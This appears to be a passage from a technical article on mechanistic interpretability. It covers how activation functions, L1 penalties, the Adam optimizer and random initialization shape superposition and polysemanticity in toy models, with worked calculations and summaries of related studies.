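Two neurons can compute an absolute value as |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), with one handling positive values and the other negative values. If the hidden neurons stayed in their linear range, the output ReLU would be the only nonlinearity, and a single ReLU can match |x| on only one side of zero. A network with three features and six neurons learned the two-neuron solution for every feature.

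The main experiment used n = 100 features, m = 40 neurons and importances I_i = 0.8^i. Without superposition, 40 neurons are enough for 20 features, which account for nearly 99 per cent of the total importance (own calculation). When p was 1 or 0.3, every neuron was monosemantic. At p = 0.1 a few neurons were slightly polysemantic, and at p = 0.03 a few were highly polysemantic and represented features of low importance. Their number grew as p fell further, and at p = 0.001 all the neurons were highly polysemantic. So features still align with the axes in a network that cannot bypass its activation function, and they still shift away from one feature per neuron as p falls.

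At intermediate sparsity, the neurons for the most important features tended to stay monosemantic. Many other neurons had one primary feature with a large weight and one or more secondary features with smaller weights. The strongest activations of such a neuron nearly all come from its primary feature, so it looks monosemantic if only those are examined. Elhage and colleagues note that this resembles how researchers have described neurons in language models, but call the resemblance only suggestive.

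### Asymmetric superposition

When Elhage and colleagues traced how one of these networks computes with shared neurons, they found a pattern they named asymmetric superposition. In an ordinary shared neuron, two features might have input weights [1, −1] and output weights [1, 1]. In the asymmetric version, the input weights are [2, −1/2] and the output weights are [1/2, 2]. Each feature's two weights still multiply to 1 in size, but the interference is very different (own calculation):

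| Active feature | Neuron's activation | Added to output 1 | Added to output 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x_1 = 1 | 2 | 1, correct | 4, should be 0 |
| x_2 = −1 | 1/2 | 1/4, should be 0 | 1, correct |

With ordinary weights, both false signals would be 1, but here one is 1/4 and the other is 4. In general, input weights of a and −1/a with output weights of 1/a and a produce false signals of a² and 1/a², so this neuron can reduce one only by increasing the other.

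That exchange is useful because a second neuron can remove the larger false signal. This neuron is active when x_1 is positive and has a strongly negative weight to output 2. If its weight is −5, for example, it turns the false signal of 4 into −1, which the output ReLU replaces with zero. When only one feature is active, the only remaining error is the smaller false signal of 0.25. Both outputs can still be wrong when both features are active. With x_1 = 1 and x_2 = −1, they are 1.25 and 0 instead of 1 and 1 (own calculation). As in the antipodal pair, such inputs are rare when the data is sparse.

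The network that Elhage and colleagues examined had two instances of this pattern and a few weights that they believe act as small conditional biases. The basic model cannot use the pattern because it reads out each feature with the same weights that stored it. The shared neuron mainly represents the first feature if we look only at its input weights, but it connects more strongly to the output for the second.

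### Penalties on activity

A penalty can favour the neuron axes without any activation function. An L1 penalty adds the absolute values of the hidden activations to the loss, and their sum depends on the orientation of the hidden vector. For a vector of length 1 in five dimensions, the sum is 1 if the vector lies along an axis and √5, or about 2.24, if it is spread equally over all five neurons (own calculation). Ordinary weight decay penalises the squares of the weights, and their sum is the same in any orientation, so it favours no direction.

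In the toy models, Elhage and colleagues could remove superposition by adding an L1 penalty to the hidden activations, but this raised the reconstruction loss. They interpret the penalty as eliminating features below some level of importance, especially those not aligned with neurons. Brains may have a similar penalty because firing uses energy. Neuroscientists often suggest that this energy use gives biological neurons a privileged basis, which Elhage and colleagues would expect if it rises no faster than the firing rate.

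### The optimizer

The training algorithm can also favour the axes. Ordinary gradient descent moves the weights in proportion to the gradient, so rotating the starting weights rotates the whole training run. Adam, which trains most large networks, scales each weight's step by a running average of that weight's squared gradients. If the gradient for two weights is (3, 4), Adam's first step changes both by the same amount, so it points about 8 degrees away from the gradient's direction. In rotated coordinates where the same gradient is (5, 0), Adam's first step follows it exactly (own calculation).

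*Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (Elhage, Lasenby and Olah, 2023) investigates a case where this may matter. The residual stream is a list of numbers that every layer of a transformer, the usual design for language models, reads from and adds to. Every connection to it passes through an adjustable matrix, so in theory no individual coordinate should have a special role. But Tim Dettmers had found that a few coordinates in large models reach values up to twenty times those of any other. In a language model with 200 million parameters, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah found that 20 to 60 of the 1,280 coordinates in a typical layer were outliers of this kind.

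They tested for a privileged basis by measuring kurtosis. If every feature points in a random direction, the coordinates of an activation vector should be roughly normally distributed, with a kurtosis of 3. The model's kurtosis was far above 3, but it fell almost exactly to 3 when they applied a random rotation to the activations. They then eliminated possible causes. The outliers remained after they removed the normalisation step's slight dependence on the axes. To test whether rounding errors were responsible, they trained models with fixed random rotations between the residual stream and the layers. These models performed as well as the original, and the kurtosis of their residual streams was almost exactly 3. When all layers shared one rotation, the heavy tails reappeared in the coordinates in which the layers did their calculations. The Adam optimiser was the most likely remaining cause,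 but they did not claim to have proved it.

Diego Caples and Rob Neuhaus tested this directly in *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*. They trained a 12-million-parameter model on simple children's stories, once with Adam and once with gradient descent with momentum, whose updates also rotate with the weights. With Adam, the excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3) rose above 100. With gradient descent, it stayed near zero, although this run needed about sixteen times as many steps to reach the same loss.

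Changing the whole optimizer changes much else about training, so a more selective test is useful. *From Attention to Activation* (2024) introduced OrthoAdam, which calculates Adam's running averages in a rotated basis, and this effectively eliminated the outliers. Together, the two results are strong evidence that Adam's treatment of individual coordinates produces the outliers in models like these. Neither shows how, and Caples and Neuhaus list the mechanism as an open question.

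*The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (Singh, 2026) studied models in which the loss depends on two weight matrices only through their product. Rotating both matrices together doesn't change this loss, and the loss of the basic toy model has the same symmetry. Singh proved that gradient descent preserves the symmetry at every step, but that Adam preserves it only for rotations that reorder the coordinates or flip their signs. In one experiment, two copies of a transformer started out computing the same function, but with different rotations inside their attention heads. When trained with Adam, they diverged at the first step, and by the end of training the products of the rotated matrices differed by 56 per cent.

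The same reasoning applies to the toy model (own inference). Two copies trained with Adam from rotated versions of the same starting weights may end with different Gram matrices, even though rotating the weights doesn't change the loss. That difference would not by itself show that features had aligned with neurons. Singh's results concern which solution an optimizer reaches, and this can depend on the coordinate system even if no feature lies on an axis.

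### Moving or removing the axes

If activation functions cause alignment, changing the directions they act along should move the features too. *The Spotlight Resonance Method* (Bird, 2025) tested this on autoencoders, which compress and reconstruct images. Bird applied tanh, a smooth function that levels off at −1 and 1, along a new set of directions instead of along the neurons. One network had 48 such directions for its 24 neurons. After training, the hidden vectors clustered around the new directions and showed no alignment with the neurons. Untrained networks showed no such clustering.

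A second study, *Emergence of Quantised Representations Isolated to Anisotropic Functions* (Bird, 2025), removed the preferred directions altogether. Ordinary tanh acts on each coordinate separately, so it turns (3, 4) into (0.995, 0.999), which points almost along the diagonal. The isotropic version keeps the vector's direction and shrinks its length from 5 to just under 1, which gives (0.60, 0.80) (own calculation). The two functions agree only along the axes.

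Bird trained five networks with each function, otherwise identical, on small colour photographs. With ordinary tanh, the hidden vectors gathered into narrow beams along the axes or the diagonals between them, but with isotropic tanh they stayed spread out. The activation function acted only after the layer Bird examined, so it could not have arranged the vectors directly. Training must have adjusted the earlier weights to suit it. A comparison using Leaky-ReLU, a ReLU that reduces negative numbers instead of removing them, gave a similar result.

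This evidence comes mostly from density plots, and Bird describes a statistical artefact that can make isotropic networks look slightly aligned. Deeper isotropic networks did form some clusters, but away from the axes. The comparison therefore supports the claim that activation functions determine whether structure lines up with particular axes, but not that they create all structure. *The Spotlight Resonance Method* adds evidence that these axes need not be the neurons. *Isotropic Activation Functions Enable Deindividuated Neurons and Adaptive Topologies* (2026) goes further and treats individual neurons as a product of the chosen functions, not as something inherent in the hidden space.

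Bird also suggests that these symmetries may explain the shapes in superposition better than a balance between capacity and interference does. On the same task, tanh networks formed perpendicular arrangements first, while Leaky-ReLU networks went straight to antipodal ones. Bird's explanation could be true of these autoencoders, but the polygons of the basic toy model form in a hidden layer with no activation function. That model's only ReLU acts on the outputs, where each axis is one of the input features.

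### Directions that exist before training

In a network with a hidden activation function, the architecture fixes the neuron axes before training, so they are the same for every random seed. A network with five hidden neurons therefore has five specific directions that features could align with. The basic model has no such special directions, because all its hidden directions are equivalent.

The axes don't determine which feature takes which neuron. Reordering the neurons leaves the output unchanged, so five features can occupy five neurons in 120 equally good ways, and which one training reaches must depend on chance. Unlucky starting weights can even leave a neuron polysemantic when there is room for every feature to have its own. The axes also don't determine how many neurons a feature uses. In the ten-feature experiment, the same five axes supported one neuron per feature when the data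 was dense and two per feature when it was very sparse. The candidate directions are known in advance here, but that leaves open whether training selects or creates a feature that settles on an axis.

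## How much of the outcome is already settled at initialization?

Ordinary training starts from random weights, which already give every feature a direction and every pair of features an overlap. Finding out how much these weights determine the outcome requires describing the untrained network and then identifying which of its random directions and overlaps remain at the end of training.

### The untrained network in numbers

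Suppose n columns of length 1 point in independent random directions in m dimensions. The squared overlap of any two columns averages 1/m, so the denominator in the formula for feature dimensionality is about 1 + (n − 1)/m. This gives

D_i ≈ m / (m + n − 1)

Elhage and colleagues found their shapes in a network with 400 features and 30 dimensions. For that network, the result is 30/429, or about 0.07. Nearly all 400 values lie between 0.06 and 0.08, and they add up to about 28 (own calculation).

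The maximum possible total is 30, so a network can use almost all its capacity without any training. This is possible with random directions because their average squared overlap is close to the minimum for that many vectors, as the theory of Guo and colleagues also assumes. Here the random average is 0.033 and the minimum is 0.031. In the grid of networks that Ivanov and colleagues trained, random columns would reach 99 per cent of the maximum at the narrowest width but only 67 per cent at the widest (own calculation).

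The individual values are much more informative than their total. This table compares random columns with an idealized trained arrangement of 30 antipodal pairs, both with zero biases (own calculation):

| | Random unit columns | 30 antipodal pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Feature dimensionality | about 0.07 for all 400 features | 0.5 for 60 features, 0 for 340 |
| Total dimensionality | 28 | 30 |
| A feature's most negative overlap | about −0.52 | −1 for each of the 60 |
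| Squared false output when one represented feature is active at strength 1 | 6.65 | 0 |

An overlap of −0.52 corresponds to an angle of 121 degrees, so a typical feature starts without a nearly antipodal partner. Even the most nearly opposite of all 79,800 pairs is usually only about 134 degrees apart. Random columns put every D_i near 0.07, so values that cluster at 1/2, 2/5 or 0 are a sign of training.

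The last row of the table shows how badly the untrained network does its task. A network that always returned zero would have a squared error of 1 on this input. The untrained network gets the active feature right but adds small false signals to about half of the other 399 outputs, and their squares sum to 6.65.

Yet a different decoder could identify the active feature before any training. The readout W^T h gives 1 for the active feature and at most about 0.52 for any other, so picking the largest response always works when one feature is active. When two features are active at equal strength, their responses average 1 and the largest response for an inactive feature is about 0.73, so picking the two largest usually still works. With five active features, the largest response for an inactive feature rises to about 1.16 and the method fails (own calculation).

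The model's own decoder can't pick out the largest response. When a single feature is active at strength 1, a bias of −0.52 would remove nearly all the false signals but also cut the true signal from 1 to 0.48.

### Rotating and relabelling the starting weights

Symmetry settles part of how the trained network depends on its starting weights. Under gradient flow, the idealized training with infinitely small steps, the weights of the basic model obey

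dW/dt = −WΦ

where Φ is the matrix of reconstruction errors and activities from the equation for the Gram matrix. Φ depends on W only through W^T W. If OW(0) replaces W(0), where O is a rotation, then W^T W starts out the same, Φ is the same at every moment, and OW(t) satisfies the equation. Rotating the starting weights therefore rotates the whole training run and changes nothing else (own derivation).

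The starting lengths, overlaps and biases determine the final shape, and the starting orientation determines the final orientation. The loss limits which shapes training can settle into, such as a pentagon or a hexagon. When the starting weights are normally distributed, as they often are, every starting orientation is equally likely, so a trained pentagon is equally likely to end up at any angle.

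Orientation is a small part of the information in the initial weights. In the 400-feature network, it accounts for only 435 of the 12,000 numbers needed to specify the weights. The other 11,565 describe lengths and overlaps (own calculation). If networks with different initial weights all end in the same few shapes, much of that detail must disappear during training.

A similar argument applies to the labels of the features. If all the features have the same importance and the same statistics, swapping the starting columns and biases of features 7 and 212 swaps their outcomes. Initialization is the only source of randomness in gradient flow on the average loss, so it alone determines which features the network pairs and which it drops. If the network represents 60 of 400 identical features as 30 pairs, it can choose and pair them in more than 10^112 ways, all with the same loss (own calculation).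 Over many random initializations, each feature would be among the 60 in 15 per cent of the runs.

Training on random batches of inputs doesn't affect the argument about rotation, because the loss on each batch also depends only on W^T W and the biases. Two networks that start from rotated copies of the same weights and see the same batches stay rotated copies of each other. But the batches can affect which features are represented. Two features with identical statistics still differ in a finite sample, so a feature may end up unrepresented because it happened to be active less often early in training. Training from one set of starting weights with several different batch orders would show how much the outcome depends on the batches rather than the initialization.

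The argument about rotation fails under Adam, as Singh's proof for a related class of models implies, but the argument about relabelling still holds because Adam's update rule treats all the features alike.

### A case in which the signs decide

Two equally important features in one hidden dimension show how much a start can settle. Each feature direction is then a single number, w_1 or w_2. The calculation below leaves out biases and considers only inputs with one active feature (own calculation). In units where dropping a feature costs 1, the loss is

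(1 − w_1²)² + (1 − w_2²)² + 2 max(0, w_1 w_2)²

If the two weights start with opposite signs, the last term is zero, and each weight moves to 1 or −1 without affecting the other. Weights that start at (0.6, −0.3) end at (1, −1), the antipodal pair, where the loss is zero.

If the signs match, each weight changes at a rate proportional to w_i (1 − w_1² − w_2²). Both weights grow or shrink by the same factor, so their ratio never changes. Weights that start at (0.6, 0.3) end at (0.89, 0.45), where the loss is 1, no better than dropping one feature. Neither weight can cross zero to reach the better solution, the antipodal pair. Random signs match half the time, so half of these networks would never reach it.

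Initialization constrains the full model less. With biases, the model can output the average value of a feature whose weight has fallen to zero, and a small negative weight then lowers the loss when the features are sparse. In two or more dimensions, columns that start too close together can also turn away from each other. But the simple case shows that initialization can determine which minimum training reaches, and even the ratio between two lengths.

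### Mixtures of the starting columns

The equation dW/dt = −WΦ has another consequence, which may seem to settle more than it does. Its solution always has the form

W(t) = W(0) A(t)

where A(t) is a matrix with a row and a column for each feature. It starts as the identity matrix and changes according to dA/dt = −AΦ. Its determinant can grow or shrink but can't reach zero in a finite time, so A(t) is always invertible (own derivation).

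Each trained column is therefore a weighted sum of the initial columns. If the initial columns span the hidden space, this rules out no arrangement, because every vector in the space is a weighted sum of them. For example, weighted sums of (1, 0) and (0, 1) include every corner of every polygon in the plane. Random columns span the space with probability 1 when there are at least as many features as dimensions, so in that case the formula is not evidence that training only recombines old directions.

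This constraint matters only for unusual initializations. If all the columns start on one line in a two-dimensional hidden space, they stay on that line, and the network never uses the second dimension. If all the weights start at zero, they stay there. Because A(t) is invertible, the columns span the same space at every finite time, although training can bring them arbitrarily close to losing a dimension.

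Since W(t)x equals W(0) times A(t)x, the trained hidden layer responds to x as the untrained one would have responded to a remixed input, A(t)x. This remixing changes which inputs give the same hidden value. With W = [0.6, −0.3], the input (0.4, 0.8) gives a hidden value of zero, the same as the input (0, 0). With W = [1, −1], it gives −0.4, and inputs with two equal values give zero instead. This change could not happen in the earlier experiment that froze W and trained a square matrix inside the hidden layer. That matrix multiplies W(0) from the left, so any input that gives zero at the start does so throughout training.

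Ordinary gradient descent, with or without random batches, keeps the form W(0)A because every step multiplies W on the right by some matrix, though very large steps could make A non-invertible. Adam breaks this rule at its first step. For example, if two features start at (1, 2) and (−0.5, −1), they and their gradients lie on one line, but Adam's first step changes both coordinates by the same size and so moves the features off that line (own calculation). Either an L1 penalty on the hidden layer or a ReLU on the hidden neurons also breaks this rule, as well as the argument about rotation. The networks in the next two experiments each have one of these, so chance can then determine which neuron represents which feature.

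### Two features on one neuron by accident

Features must share neurons when a network has too few, but Lecomte and colleagues (2023) showed in *Incidental polysemanticity* that features can also share a neuron when there are enough for each to have its own. Their network was close to the basic toy model, with the same weights for encoding and decoding, a ReLU on the output and no biases. It had at least as many hidden neurons as features, and an L1 penalty on the hidden activations favoured aligning features with individual neurons. Each training input had exactly one active feature, at strength 1.

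Each feature starts with a small random weight to every neuron, and two forces act on these weights. The reconstruction error makes each weight grow at a rate proportional to its size. The penalty shrinks every weight by the same amount, however large it is. At any moment there is a threshold,

θ = λ / (1 − ||W_i||²)

where λ is the strength of the penalty and ||W_i||² is the feature's squared length. Weights larger than θ grow and smaller ones shrink. As the feature approaches full length, the threshold rises and eliminates larger and larger weights, until only one is left. Lecomte and colleagues call this a winner-take-all dynamic, and its duration is proportional to 1/λ.

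If we ignore interference from other features, the neuron with the largest initial weight wins, though its lead can be slight. With 256 neurons, the largest initial weight is typically about 0.19 and the next largest about 0.17 (own calculation).

Two features may have their largest weight on the same neuron, which happens with probability 1/m. If the two weights have the same sign, each feature produces a false signal in the other's output. Both weights come under pressure to shrink, and at least one feature usually has to settle on a different neuron. If the signs are opposite, the false signals are negative, the output ReLU removes them, and nothing pushes the features apart. Their neuron becomes polysemantic. Half of the collisions are of this harmless kind, so with n(n − 1)/2 pairs of features the expected number of polysemantic neurons is about

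n² / (4m)

Lecomte and colleagues tested this formula with 256 features and between 256 and 4,096 neurons, and reported that both the trend and the constant 1/4 were fairly accurate. The formula predicts 64 polysemantic neurons at the smallest width and 4 at the largest. The predicted number falls below one only above 16,384 neurons, 64 times the number of features (own calculation).

Such a neuron holds an antipodal pair, the same arrangement that sparse features form when there are too few dimensions for each to have its own. On these inputs, two features on one neuron have the same reconstruction error and the same penalty as two features on separate neurons, so the starting weights determine which arrangement forms.

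That equality depends on the training data, in which two features are never active together. In a comment published with the report, a reader predicted that polysemanticity would fall sharply, perhaps to zero, if features were sometimes active at the same time. Lecomte and colleagues agreed that the assumption matters, but thought it fairly realistic because most unrelated features rarely occur together. Once a pair has settled on one neuron, moving one of the features a small distance ε towards an empty neuron increases the penalty in proportion to ε but reduces interference only in proportion to ε² (own calculation). Joint activity might therefore prevent some pairs from forming early in training, but it would be less likely to separate them later.

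The experiment also relies on a neuron being able to take both positive and negative activations. A hidden ReLU would rule out negative activations, so two features could not share a neuron in this way. Lecomte and colleagues say that L1 penalties are not the main source of privileged bases in modern networks, and they suggest studying other causes of winner-take-all behaviour. The abstract of a later version, *What Causes Polysemanticity?*, adds neural noise as a cause. It is still unknown how much of the polysemanticity in large networks arises by accident.

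The remedy for polysemanticity depends on its cause. If neurons are polysemantic because there are too few of them, adding enough for every feature should help. But accidental sharing persists until the number of neurons is roughly the square of the number of features. Lecomte and colleagues suggest splitting a shared neuron into two copies, adding a little noise to each and training further, in the hope that each copy comes to represent one of the features.

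The square of the number of features also appears in a proof about sparse autoencoders, which are meant to extract features from a trained network's activity. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) shows that if an autoencoder has at least n² neurons for n features, then with high probability each feature starts with its own neuron that is, by chance, strongly aligned with it and only weakly aligned with the others. The proof depends on this initial alignment, which training then makes nearly perfect. For 256 features, the initial alignment is about 3.3 times the typical size (own calculation).

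### Starting biases that give each feature a neuron

If random initialization can make neurons polysemantic, choosing the initial values deliberately might make them monosemantic. Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger tried this in *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models* (2022) with 512 features, about eight of them active at a time. A fixed random matrix compressed the features into 64 numbers, and the network had to recover the features from those numbers using a layer of ReLU neurons, usually 1,024 of them. Unlike in the basic toy model, the compression is not trained, and the number of neurons can vary independently of the number of dimensions.

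They activated one feature at a time and measured each neuron's response. They counted a neuron as monosemantic if its strongest response made up more than 99.9 per cent of the sum of its responses to all the features.

With ordinary starting biases near zero, the result depended on the learning rate. Low rates left many polysemantic neurons, most of which responded to a large share of the features. At the highest rate, 503 features had one monosemantic neuron each, five had two, and the other four had nearly monosemantic neurons. The final losses were indistinguishable, so networks trained on the same kind of data can do the task equally well by very different methods.

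The monosemantic neurons had moderately negative biases and the polysemantic ones had positive biases, so Jermyn and colleagues lowered all the starting biases by 1. At that level no neuron activates, and the network has no gradient to learn from. They therefore added a weak decay that pulled only the biases towards zero until some neurons began to activate. They switched the decay off for the second half of training so that the network would finish at a minimum of the original loss.

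These networks became highly monosemantic at every learning rate, and their loss was comparable to that of the other networks. For features this sparse, the exact starting bias hardly mattered as long as it was below about −0.125, where 30 to 50 per cent of the neurons were monosemantic. The share dropped quickly above that value. A likely reason is that a neuron with a strongly negative bias first responds only to the features that happen to excite it most, and so begins to specialize before the others can affect it (own inference).

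About 65 polysemantic neurons remained with 64 input dimensions, 33 with 32, and 130 with 128, so the count was roughly one more than the number of input dimensions. These neurons together compute a linear correction to the output. The negative biases did not remove them, so this part of the solution seems to depend on the task rather than the initialization.

This is the clearest toy-model demonstration that initialization can affect which solution a network reaches, because the networks trained with and without the change have the same architecture, task and final loss function. But with ordinary initial biases, changing the learning rate alone moved the networks from mostly polysemantic to mostly monosemantic, so the starting weights alone cannot have determined the outcome. The decay on the biases also changes the training procedure, not just the initialization.

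Jermyn and colleagues tentatively think that the solutions lie in separate basins of the loss. If a path of constant loss connected the solutions, they would expect the number of monosemantic neurons to keep drifting after the loss stopped falling, but they saw little sign of this when features were equally frequent.

The losses are not equal on every task. When the network had to return the absolute values of the features, the more monosemantic solutions had a lower loss. Negative starting biases were not enough for this task, and the method also needed a high learning rate or a slower decay. On the original task, the monosemantic solutions did slightly worse with 256 to 512 neurons and slightly better with more than 512. Initialization therefore has the most influence where the solutions have equal losses.

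### Random features that stay fixed and features that change

A network can learn a task without changing its hidden features much. If the hidden layer is wide, its randomly initialized neurons already respond to the input in many different ways, and training may only need to find output weights that combine them well. In this regime, which theorists call lazy or fixed-feature, initialization determines the features and training only adjusts how the network uses them. In the feature-learning regime, by contrast, the hidden weights change substantially.

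Shang, Wakayama and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Statistical Feature Learning in Mean-Field Langevin Dynamics*, make the distinction between lazy training and feature learning precise for networks with one hidden layer. They describe a network by the distribution of its neurons' input weights, together with its output weights. The distribution determines which functions the network can build, and the output weights pick one of them. Lazy training keeps this set of functions roughly the same, while feature learning changes it.

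They analyse an idealized form of training that adds random noise to the weights and penalizes distributions that are too concentrated. In their simplest example, the correct answer depends only on the input's position along one hidden direction. The neurons begin spread evenly over all the allowed weights. If the noise is low enough, training concentrates them near the hidden direction (or, for some target functions, near that direction and its opposite), even though the penalty discourages this. The prediction error then shrinks roughly in proportion to d/N, where d is the number of input dimensions and N is the number of examples.

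Where the neurons gather in this model depends on the data, not on the random initialization. For any positive noise level, the penalized loss has only one minimum, and training converges to it. But the theory describes the neurons as a distribution, so it doesn't predict where each one ends up. In a network with a few dozen neurons, those individual positions may be most of what differs between runs.

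A network can also pass from one regime to the other. *Provable Scaling Laws of Feature Emergence from Learning Dynamics of Grokking* (Tian, 2025) studies networks that first memorize their training examples and much later begin to get new examples right, a delay known as grokking. One experiment trained networks with 2,048 hidden neurons to add hours on a 71-hour clock, using 2,016 of the 5,041 possible sums, and averaged results over 15 runs.

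At first the output weights change a great deal while the hidden weights hardly move, so the network memorizes the sums using random features. The training signal that reaches the hidden layer in this period is small but comes to carry information about the correct answers. Each neuron then changes almost independently of the others, moving uphill on a function that Tian calls the energy:

E(w) = ½ ||Y^T σ(Xw)||²

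Here w contains the neuron's input weights, X the training inputs, Y the correct answers (with their average subtracted) and σ the activation function. The energy is high when the neuron's responses are strongly related to the answers, and its peaks are the features that emerge. Later the neurons begin to interact, and the training signal shifts towards features that are still missing.

Tian proved that, for clock addition with an odd number of hours, a squaring activation function and all possible sums as data, every peak of the energy is a wave of a single frequency. With 71 hours there are 35 frequencies (own count), all with equally high peaks. The task fixes this list before training. Which frequency a neuron takes depends on where it starts, at least until the neurons interact. The phase of its wave also depends on the start, since shifting the wave leaves the energy unchanged (own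 inference). Similarly, in the toy model the loss determines the shape and the start determines its orientation.

Whether the hidden features changed at all depended on weight decay rather than initialization. Networks trained with a weight decay of 0.0002 went on to learn waves, but without weight decay, the signal to the hidden layer died away once the network had memorized its examples, and the networks did not grok. In the theory, an extremely wide hidden layer has a similar effect, because random features then fit the examples so well that little error is left to change them.

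The trained networks of the basic toy model are clearly not in the lazy regime. Training has to widen the angle between two random directions in 30 dimensions by about 46 degrees to form an antipodal pair, even from the most favourable starting angle. The runs with a frozen W, in contrast, are an extreme case of fixed features.

### Sparse autoencoders on untrained transformers

In large networks, where the true features are unknown, researchers mainly score the candidate features from sparse autoencoders by measuring how well they rebuild the network's activity, or by having a language model describe each candidate and testing how well the description predicts when the candidate is active. If high scores reflected something the network had learned, an untrained network should score much lower.

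In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) made this comparison on Pythia, a family of openly available language models. They trained sparse autoencoders on the ordinary models and on versions with weights randomized in several ways. In many settings, both kinds of score were similar for the trained and randomized versions.

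One reading is that much of the structure that autoencoders find comes from the text and remains even when the weights are random. The toy model makes this plausible. If a layer has 512 dimensions and gives each of 50,000 words a random direction, the largest overlap between one word's direction and any other's is only about 0.19 (own calculation). A candidate feature that responds to one word could then be easy to find and describe before any training.

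High scores may also be too easy to get. Shi and colleagues describe a related result from *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), in which the autoencoder's directions could move only slightly from their random starting values. These autoencoders scored close to fully trained ones on several common evaluations, so a high score is weak evidence that an autoencoder has found the network's own directions. The result has no bearing on what the network contained before training, because it was the autoencoder that was kept close to random, not the network.

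Heap and colleagues recommend comparing every such result with a randomized network and measuring how abstract the recovered features are. Abstraction might distinguish trained networks from randomized ones better than the usual scores do. Random weights can preserve information about whether a certain word is present, but there is less reason to expect them to produce a direction for something that depends on many words together, such as sarcasm.

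## Does training pick out directions that already existed?

An untrained network already has a direction for every input feature, and its hidden space has room for any arrangement that training could reach. This suggests that training only selects from what already exists. Whether that is right depends on what has to exist before training, and where.

### The argument for selection

The argument rests on three facts about the basic toy model:

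- The hidden space contains every direction before training, including whichever one a feature ends up with.
- Every input feature already has its own column of W, and training never adds one.
- The architecture fixes the space of possible weights. A network with 400 features and 30 hidden dimensions has 12,400 adjustable numbers, including the biases. Every possible version of the network is one point in a space with 12,400 dimensions, and training only moves the network from one point to another.

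Under ordinary gradient descent the connection is closer still, because the trained columns are always weighted sums of the starting ones.

The best evidence that training picks out existing directions comes from wide networks. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* divides the random neurons of a sparse autoencoder into one group per feature and picks the best-aligned neuron in each group, so every feature has a different neuron before training. However, with 256 features, 256 neurons per group and 1,000 dimensions, the chosen neuron typically starts about 85 degrees away from its feature, compared with 90 degrees for no alignment (own calculation). Training therefore still has to turn the neuron nearly all the way towards its feature.

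### The argument for creation

All three facts are true, but two of them would hold however the weights changed. Overwriting the weights with random numbers, or setting them by hand to form a perfect pentagon, would also move the network to a point that was already in the space of possible weights. Those two facts therefore can't show what kind of change training makes.

The fact about columns is more informative, because it concerns the actual starting weights. But it shows only that each feature starts with a direction, not that the directions are usefully arranged. Useful arrangements are possible at the start, but they almost never occur by chance. If five directions in a plane are random, the first determines a regular pentagon, and the chance that the other four fall within 5 degrees of its remaining corners, one near each, is about 1 in 70,000. In 30 dimensions, the chance that two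 given directions start within 10 degrees of opposite is less than 1 in 10^23 (own calculations).

Selection, in the ordinary sense, requires candidates that already exist. *Residual-Guided Randomized Neural Networks* (2026) describes a training method that works this way. At each stage, the method draws a pool of random hidden features and scores each one by how much adding it alone would reduce the remaining error. It then permanently adds the few highest-scoring features, without changing them, and recalculates the output weights.

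The same method could find a pentagon in the toy model, since a computer can easily draw 70,000 random networks and keep the best, but it could not find 30 antipodal pairs in 30 dimensions. Gradient descent finds those pairs by gradually changing a single set of columns, without choosing among candidates.

Training can select a shape from a list that the task determines and also form an arrangement that the network did not have. A defender of selection can argue that the candidates don't have to be in the network, because the critical points of the loss, such as the square, pentagon and hexagon, are a much better list of candidates than the space of all possible weights. The starting weights contain none of these shapes, so training still has to form the one it selects.

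It is more natural to say that training selects directions when features align with neurons. The neuron axes exist before training, and in the experiments on incidental polysemanticity, each feature usually ended up on the neuron to which it had the largest starting weight.

### Four ways for a feature to exist in a network

The two sides can agree on all these facts and still disagree about whether the feature "already existed". There are at least four things this could mean:

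- A direction is available for the feature.
- The feature's input moves the hidden layer along a direction.
- Some decoder can recover the feature's value from the hidden layer.
- The network's own output makes use of the feature.

Shi and colleagues make similar distinctions in a six-level scale of claims about features. The lowest level requires only that some decoder does better than a guess made without the hidden layer. The highest requires an explanation that predicts how the network behaves under changes the explanation was not fitted to. Recovery and use are separate levels, because information can be recoverable without affecting the output. A later layer can also use a feature without reconstructing its value accurately.

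Training doesn't change which directions are available. In the model with a hidden ReLU, activations can't be negative, so with five neurons the hidden vector can point in only 1/32 of all directions, and this restriction stays the same throughout training.

In the basic model, every feature changes the hidden layer's activations at the start, and training removes this effect for the features it drops. With a hidden ReLU, a feature can lack this effect even before training, because a feature whose column of weights is all negative activates no neurons when it is active alone. With ten features and five neurons, about 27 per cent of random initializations contain at least one such feature (own calculation).

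**Recovery.** Shi and colleagues use a definition of superposition, taken from Prieto and colleagues, with two requirements. Each feature in the set must overlap with at least one other, and a single decoder must recover every feature in the set to a stated accuracy. They measure the accuracy of feature i by

R_i^2 = 1 − (average squared error) / (variance of the feature)

A score of 1 means perfect recovery, and 0 means that the decoder does no better than always guessing the average.

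The answer depends heavily on which decoders are allowed. Take two very sparse features in one dimension, with starting weights W = [0.6, −0.3] and no biases. The model's own readout returns the features at 36 and 9 per cent of their true strength, which gives scores of about 0.59 and 0.17. A decoder with separate weights could divide h by 0.6 and by −0.3 before applying the ReLU, which would bring both scores close to 1 (own calculation). So at an accuracy of 0.9, the untrained features are in superposition for a decoder with free weights, but not for the model's own readout. After training to [1, −1], they are in superposition for both.

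If the starting weights are [0.6, 0.3] instead, no decoder can recover every input. The inputs (0.4, 0) and (0, 0.8) both give a hidden value of 0.24, so any decoder gives the same output for both.

With more dimensions, an unrestricted decoder can recover many features from an untrained network. In the basic model with 400 features and 30 dimensions, random columns give a different hidden vector for every input with up to 15 active features. A decoder with perfect precision and unlimited time could therefore recover all 400 features from such inputs, although it might have to search more than 10^26 combinations. It would do worse if training arranged 60 of the features into 30 antipodal pairs. The other 340 would leave almost no trace in the hidden vector, and two partners at strengths 0.8 and 0.5 would give the same hidden vector as the first alone at 0.3 (own calculation). So if a feature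 existed whenever some decoder could recover it, training would mostly destroy features.

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) describes a related problem with a stronger kind of test. To check whether a network implements a particular algorithm, researchers often look for a map between its hidden states and the algorithm's variables. They then swap parts of the hidden state between two inputs and see whether the output changes as it would in the algorithm. Sutter and colleagues proved that if the map can be any invertible function, then under fairly weak conditions every network passes this test for every algorithm.

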